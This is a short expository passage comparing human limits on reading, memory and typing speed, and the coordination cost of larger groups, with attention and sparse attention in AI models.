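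A person with ten times the budget would still read at about 20 bits per second and keep about four chunks in mind. Training helps up to a point. A typist who goes from the average of 51 words a minute to 120 becomes 2.4 times as fast, but nobody could reach 510, ten times the average. Larger gains have to come from tools, such as a search engine that finds the right page or a spreadsheet that keeps a tally, and from working with other people.

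Ten times as many people can do ten times as many separate jobs, and unlike instances of one model, they bring different memories. The work of coordinating them grows much like the computation in attention. Ten people form 45 pairs, while 100 people form 4,950. An organisation can reduce this to 495 by dividing the 100 people into ten teams whose leaders talk to each other. As with sparse attention, having fewer connections creates a risk that someone never hears a fact they need.
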